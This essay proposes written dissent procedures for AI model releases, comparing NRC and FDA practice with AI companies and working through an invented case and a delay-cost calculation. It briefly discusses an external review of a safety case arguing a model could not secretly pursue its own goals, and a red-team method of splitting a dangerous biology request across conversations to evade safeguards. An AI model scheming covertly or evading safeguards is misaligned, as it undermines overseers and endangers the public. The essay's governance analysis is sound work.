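An NRC engineer or FDA reviewer who objects to an approval can look up who will respond and what will be kept on file. AI companies publish much less about how they handle objections, although Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* now identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The table compares the two agencies with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

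| | NRC | FDA | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before signing (non-concurrence) or after adoption (DPO); targets of 11–15 and 11–21 business days | Mostly in reviews written before the decision; urgent appeals within the drug center take about 50 business days | Anthropic collects comments before approving a Risk Report; no published deadline for an answer |
| Independence of the second look | DPO panel, normally with one member from the objector's list | Temporary panel for urgent appeals; sometimes an outside advisory committee | Mostly internal groups; METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's reports |
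| Who decides | The document's signer or, for a DPO, usually the head of the office that issued it | A designated official, whom superiors can overrule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic), leadership (OpenAI), Launch Review forum (Google DeepMind) |
| Duty to give reasons | Detailed written reply | Memorandum on how disagreements affected the decision | Anthropic must justify the overall risk; no published duty to answer an objector |
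| Appeal | DPO only, to the Executive Director or the commissioners | To the center director, then the commissioner | None published for technical objections |
| Publication | Managers decide case by case | The law requires a summary of disagreements after approval of a new drug | Voluntary and rare |
| Protection of the dissenter | Ban on reprisal; a surrogate can file for the objector | Ban on retaliation; federal whistleblower law | Whistleblower laws; Anthropic's policy protects people who report breaches |
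| Follow-up | Managers track agreed tasks; the agency keeps DPO files for 30 years | The agency can require a later trial | Anthropic re-examines some past decisions; no published check on objections |

The companies are furthest behind on giving reasons and hearing appeals, and they could fix both without a new law. On follow-up, Anthropic has a rule that others could build on. Its policy requires each Risk Report to discuss certain decisions, made since the last report, to use a model internally, and whether those decisions still look reasonable in light of new information. The policy does not also require the company to revisit the objections.

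Outsiders often have to guess whether anyone in a company can challenge its managers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the Emirati company G42 half marks on this point because its governance board "can be assumed to play an advice and challenge role". Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, but an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin.

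### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike the two agencies, an AI company judges its own product. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes decision records for AI companies and points to a stricter standard of independence at NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. A panel of employees might have separate managers, but its budget would still come from the company that wants to release the model.

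The agencies also have legal duties to keep and disclose records. A company has much more freedom to decide what to write down, how long to keep it and who can read it. If it wants its dissent files to survive a change of leadership, it has to commit to record-keeping rules in advance, for example in its safety framework.

Outside review can also be too slow for AI release schedules. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six people worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months, to produce a single round of criticism. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A dissent panel on that schedule could not review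 a whole safety case, but it could examine one disputed claim.

Staff may also start using a model long before its release. In the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Google DeepMind's safety-case reviews cover some internal uses, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "internal deployment" in the Gemini safety case meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A dissent procedure should begin when a company first proposes to let staff use a model or let it run on its own, because the main risk may have passed or already caused harm by the public launch.

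Companies that run a model on their own computers have an advantage over drug makers and reactor owners, because they can change the model's safeguards within hours. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Any conditions the company attaches to the release are almost worthless. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project overseen by a board with legal powers, recommends a supermajority vote for decisions that may be irreversible. Companies could require the same vote to override an objection to publishing weights.

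Reviewers of an AI release can also test many of their disagreements quickly, which was not possible for the AP1000 shield building or eteplirsen. If a reviewer thinks a safeguard is easy to evade, someone can try to evade it the same day.

### Does dissent improve decisions?

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave groups a problem in which they could identify the best option only by combining the different information each member held. Groups whose members all preferred the same inferior option beforehand hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with disagreement did significantly better, even when every member started out wrong, and better still if one member was right. They did better mainly because they discussed the problem more intensely.

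A mistaken objection can still make a group share information it would otherwise have overlooked, which is a good reason not to judge a dissent procedure by how often the dissenters turn out to be right. But the groups in the experiment were looking for a best option that the researchers already knew. A release decision may have no such answer, and an employee who objects to a release may be risking their career.

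Research on companies is less encouraging. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), an analysis of data from 78 articles, challenges the common belief that disagreement among managers about strategy improves decisions and company performance. Disputes over a company's direction can turn into contests over power and budgets. The paper's finding may not apply to a narrower dispute over whether a safeguard works, but it is a reason to keep objections specific.

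A company could also assign someone to argue against each release. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) is by a researcher who compared real dissenters with assigned devil's advocates in an experiment and doubts that pretended disagreement stimulates thought as well as the real kind. An investment firm described in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* uses a more demanding version. After choosing a stock, the firm has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. This is the closest of these examples to a written minority view, but one firm's practice does not show that writing an objection down works better than saying it aloud.

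Work on AI safety cases offers practical advice but little measurement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a review in three stages, in which the builders of a safety case, then colleagues who did not help build it, and then outsiders look for its weaknesses. The builders record each doubt and revise the argument after each stage. The evidence for this method comes from practitioners' reports, not controlled comparisons.

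Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own views before discussing a case, so that the first confident speaker does not sway the others. They also wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments for why the safety case might be inadequate. Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the 2024 CrowdStrike failure in response, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any deception. They also could not determine whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release. An objector should therefore start by stating exactly which decision they dispute.

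### An invented example

In this invented example, a company plans to release a model called Larch on its website on March 10. Larch's biology capabilities are strong enough that the company's safety framework requires safeguards against misuse. The safeguards team has tested them and recommends release. Reyes, a reviewer who specializes in biological risks, disagrees and files a one-page dissent on March 9.

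| Item | Reyes's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision in dispute | Public release of Larch on March 10 with the current biological safeguards |
| Objection | We tested the safeguards one conversation at a time. A user could spread a dangerous request across several conversations. |
| Evidence | I got three partial answers this way in two days. Nobody has tested it systematically. |
| Consequence if I am right | People without specialist training could get help that our framework requires us to block |
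| Prediction | Five experienced testers who are new to Larch, with 40 hours each, will get complete answers to at least 3 of the 20 questions in our restricted test set. I put the chance of this at 60%. |
| What would change my mind | No complete answers |
| Proposal | Wait until our monitoring can link conversations from the same user |

The company must have the form on file before it decides. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a company logs a challenge after deciding, the record can show that someone heard the objection but not that it could have changed anything. The prediction is useful because it commits Reyes to a result that could count against the objection.

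The release stops for ten days. The head of internal audit, who does not report to the executive in charge of Larch, appoints a panel of three: an engineer from another product, someone from Reyes's list of suggestions, and an outside specialist. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a good model for choosing the specialist, since they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. The panel and Reyes agree on a short summary of the dispute, as they would in an NRC review. Each member writes a separate assessment before the panel meets.

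The panel also arranges the test that Reyes proposed. The five testers get complete answers to two of the 20 questions. That is fewer than Reyes predicted, but a result of zero would have settled the matter. Panel members can recommend approval, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the company's Safety Advisory Group similar options. Two members recommend waiting for the new monitoring, and one recommends releasing the model.

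Holt, the executive in charge, decides on March 20 to release it. In a memorandum, Holt answers the panel's main argument by pointing out that the existing monitoring flagged four of the five testers within two days, but concedes that the fifth got through unnoticed. Holt attaches two conditions to the release. Until the new monitoring works, only users whose identity the company has verified may ask about the disputed topics. New testers must also repeat the test within 30 days.

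Under the memorandum, the company will also reopen the decision if the new testers get complete answers to three or more questions, or if it confirms one case of serious misuse. It will then turn off the disputed topics for everyone within 24 hours and recall the panel. Holt makes a forecast too, giving an 80 percent chance that the new testers will get no more than one complete answer. Executives who override a forecast should have to make their own, because otherwise only the objector has made a prediction that can be proved wrong.

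The board receives Reyes's form, the panel's report and Holt's memorandum on March 20, before the release. The directors have time to ask about the decision or stop it, though it doesn't need their approval. If Holt wanted to publish Larch's weights, two thirds of the directors would have to agree first.

On April 19, the head of internal audit compares the predictions with the results of the second test. The new testers got one complete answer, so Holt's forecast was right and the decision stands. This doesn't show that Reyes was wrong, because the company tightened access in response to the objection. A lack of reported misuse wouldn't show that either, since serious attempts are probably rare and hard to detect.

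Internal audit should therefore also examine how Holt reached the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. They worry that judging people only by results encourages the wrong kind of caution, as when a surgeon keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

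### When a ten-day delay is worth its cost

The benefit of waiting depends on four things:

- *p*, the chance that the objection is right
- *f*, the chance that the review finds the flaw and the company fixes it
- *q*, the chance that the flaw would otherwise lead to a disaster
- *L*, the cost of that disaster

The expected benefit is *p × f × q × L*. Waiting makes sense if this exceeds the losses from the delay, which should include what users lose by getting the model later.

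Suppose the objection has a 20 percent chance of being right and the review has a 50 percent chance of leading to a fix. An unfixed flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected benefit of waiting is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $100 million. If each day of delay costs $5 million, a ten-day delay would cost $50 million, so the company should wait. Each row below uses these assumptions except for the changes listed.

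| Change in assumptions | Expected benefit of waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $50 million | Wait |
| The objection has a 5% chance of being right | $25 million | $50 million | Release |
| The review has a 10% chance of leading to a fix | $20 million | $50 million | Release |
| The flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster | $10 million | $50 million | Release |
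| The disaster costs $1 billion | $1 million | $50 million | Release |
| The company counts only the tenth of the harm that it would have to pay for | $10 million | $50 million | Release |
| The flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but the company holds back only the disputed topics, at $0.5 million a day | $10 million | $5 million | Wait |

A ten-day delay is not obviously right, because plausible changes to the assumptions often reverse the result. With the other assumptions at their starting values, the company breaks even on the delay if the flaw has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster. No expert can reliably distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 for an event that has never happened. The size of the disaster is almost as uncertain. Barrett and colleagues found no definition of "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's safety case and chose their own, which includes any single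 incident with losses above $1 billion. A disaster with losses just above $1 billion would not justify the delay in this example.

The calculation still helps show where people disagree. Reyes and Holt may agree on the chance of a flaw but disagree about how much damage it could do, and more testing of the safeguards would not resolve that.

The row in which the company counts only a tenth of the harm shows why it should not do this calculation alone. The company pays for the delay, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. An executive can therefore honestly conclude that waiting isn't worth it for the company, even when it would be for society as a whole. Outside members of the panel and the board should ask whose losses the company has counted.

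Holding back only the disputed topics is often the best choice because it delays much less of the release. The company could have released the rest of Larch on March 10 and used the ten days to review the biology safeguards. That works only if it can block those topics reliably, which is one of Reyes's doubts. If it can't, it has to delay the whole model. Companies do sometimes accept delays for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning training run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

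### Vetoes and too many objections

Holt can release the model on day ten whatever the panel finds, and Reyes can't get another pause on the same issue without significant new evidence. These limits keep the ten-day pause from being a veto, which a company racing its competitors might otherwise take it to be. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a similar balance, in which any staff member who fears an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a short halt, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

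Some people think an objector should have more power than this. Rosenbacke and colleagues, for example, eventually want an independent supervisor who can stop certain releases and training runs. An outside institution would hold that veto, but a company doesn't need to wait for such an institution to record dissent well. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting the records they recommend.

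People may file more objections if filing one can pause a release. The NRC's small caseload is only weak evidence that the number of objections would be manageable, because an NRC objection doesn't guarantee a ten-day pause. A company could reserve the pause for objections about safeguards that its framework requires, and give other objections a short written reply.

In this design, the head of internal audit would decide which objections qualify and record the reasons. The executive who wants to release the model should not make that decision.

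The form would also exclude some of the people a company most needs to hear from. A tester with a vague doubt, like those who tried OpenAI's GPT-4o update, should get two more days with the model and a colleague to help turn the doubt into a test. If they can't devise a test, the doubt should still go into the file in the tester's own words. Over time, the company could learn whether these doubts tend to come before real problems.

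### Lawsuits, leaks and small teams

Company lawyers may object most strongly to the written record. In an American lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents, and sending a technical review to a lawyer does not by itself make it confidential. A memo in which an expert predicted the harm that later occurred would be damaging evidence. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to raise concerns only by phone or in person.

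But the file can also help a company that behaved reasonably. Holt's memorandum shows that the company tested the objection, limited access and arranged a second test. The file would hurt a company that ignored a serious warning, but protecting such a company is not a good reason to avoid keeping records. Still, a careful company might lose a case because a jury sees the warning more clearly after a disaster than anyone could have before it. No form can remove that risk, and some companies will probably write less because of it.

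Leaks are easier to limit. The form should describe a weakness only in general terms, with the technical details in a separate file that few people can open. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose telling the public that a record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep the evidence and the challengers' names. Until an independent supervisor exists, the board could hold them.

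Keeping Reyes's name from the public would not hide it from colleagues if only three people in the company understand biological safeguards. A company can make objectors less conspicuous by having every reviewer write an assessment, as the FDA does. Reyes would then be one of several people with a signed assessment on file, including any who supported the release.

The company should also check how objectors are treated afterwards. For two years, someone outside their chain of command could track their ratings, pay and assignments and investigate any sharp drop. In its 2023 directive, the NRC took a step in this direction by asking its Inspector General to make reasonable efforts to supply counts of reprisal allegations and of the investigations that confirmed them. Departing employees also need to be free to speak. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could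 stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

### A record that protects only the decision-maker

An executive could follow every step of this procedure and still ignore the objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this danger when they write that if a record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". Holt could copy reasons from an earlier memorandum, set a trigger that nothing would ever reach, and later cite the file, including Reyes's two weeks of work, as proof of careful thought.

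One proposal is to count how many decisions changed after a challenge, which its proponents consider more informative than the number of releases a company stopped. A company that received 30 objections in two years and changed nothing would need to explain why. But executives could raise the count by making trivial changes, and a company with good safeguards might have few decisions that needed changing.

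An outside auditor should therefore read a sample of the files, including some in which the objector withdrew. For each file, the auditor could check whether the memorandum answered the actual objection, whether the company met its conditions on time, and whether a real failure could set off the reopening trigger. The auditor should also speak to objectors like Reyes, who could say whether the panel understood the argument, and to colleagues who stayed silent, who could explain why they did not file.
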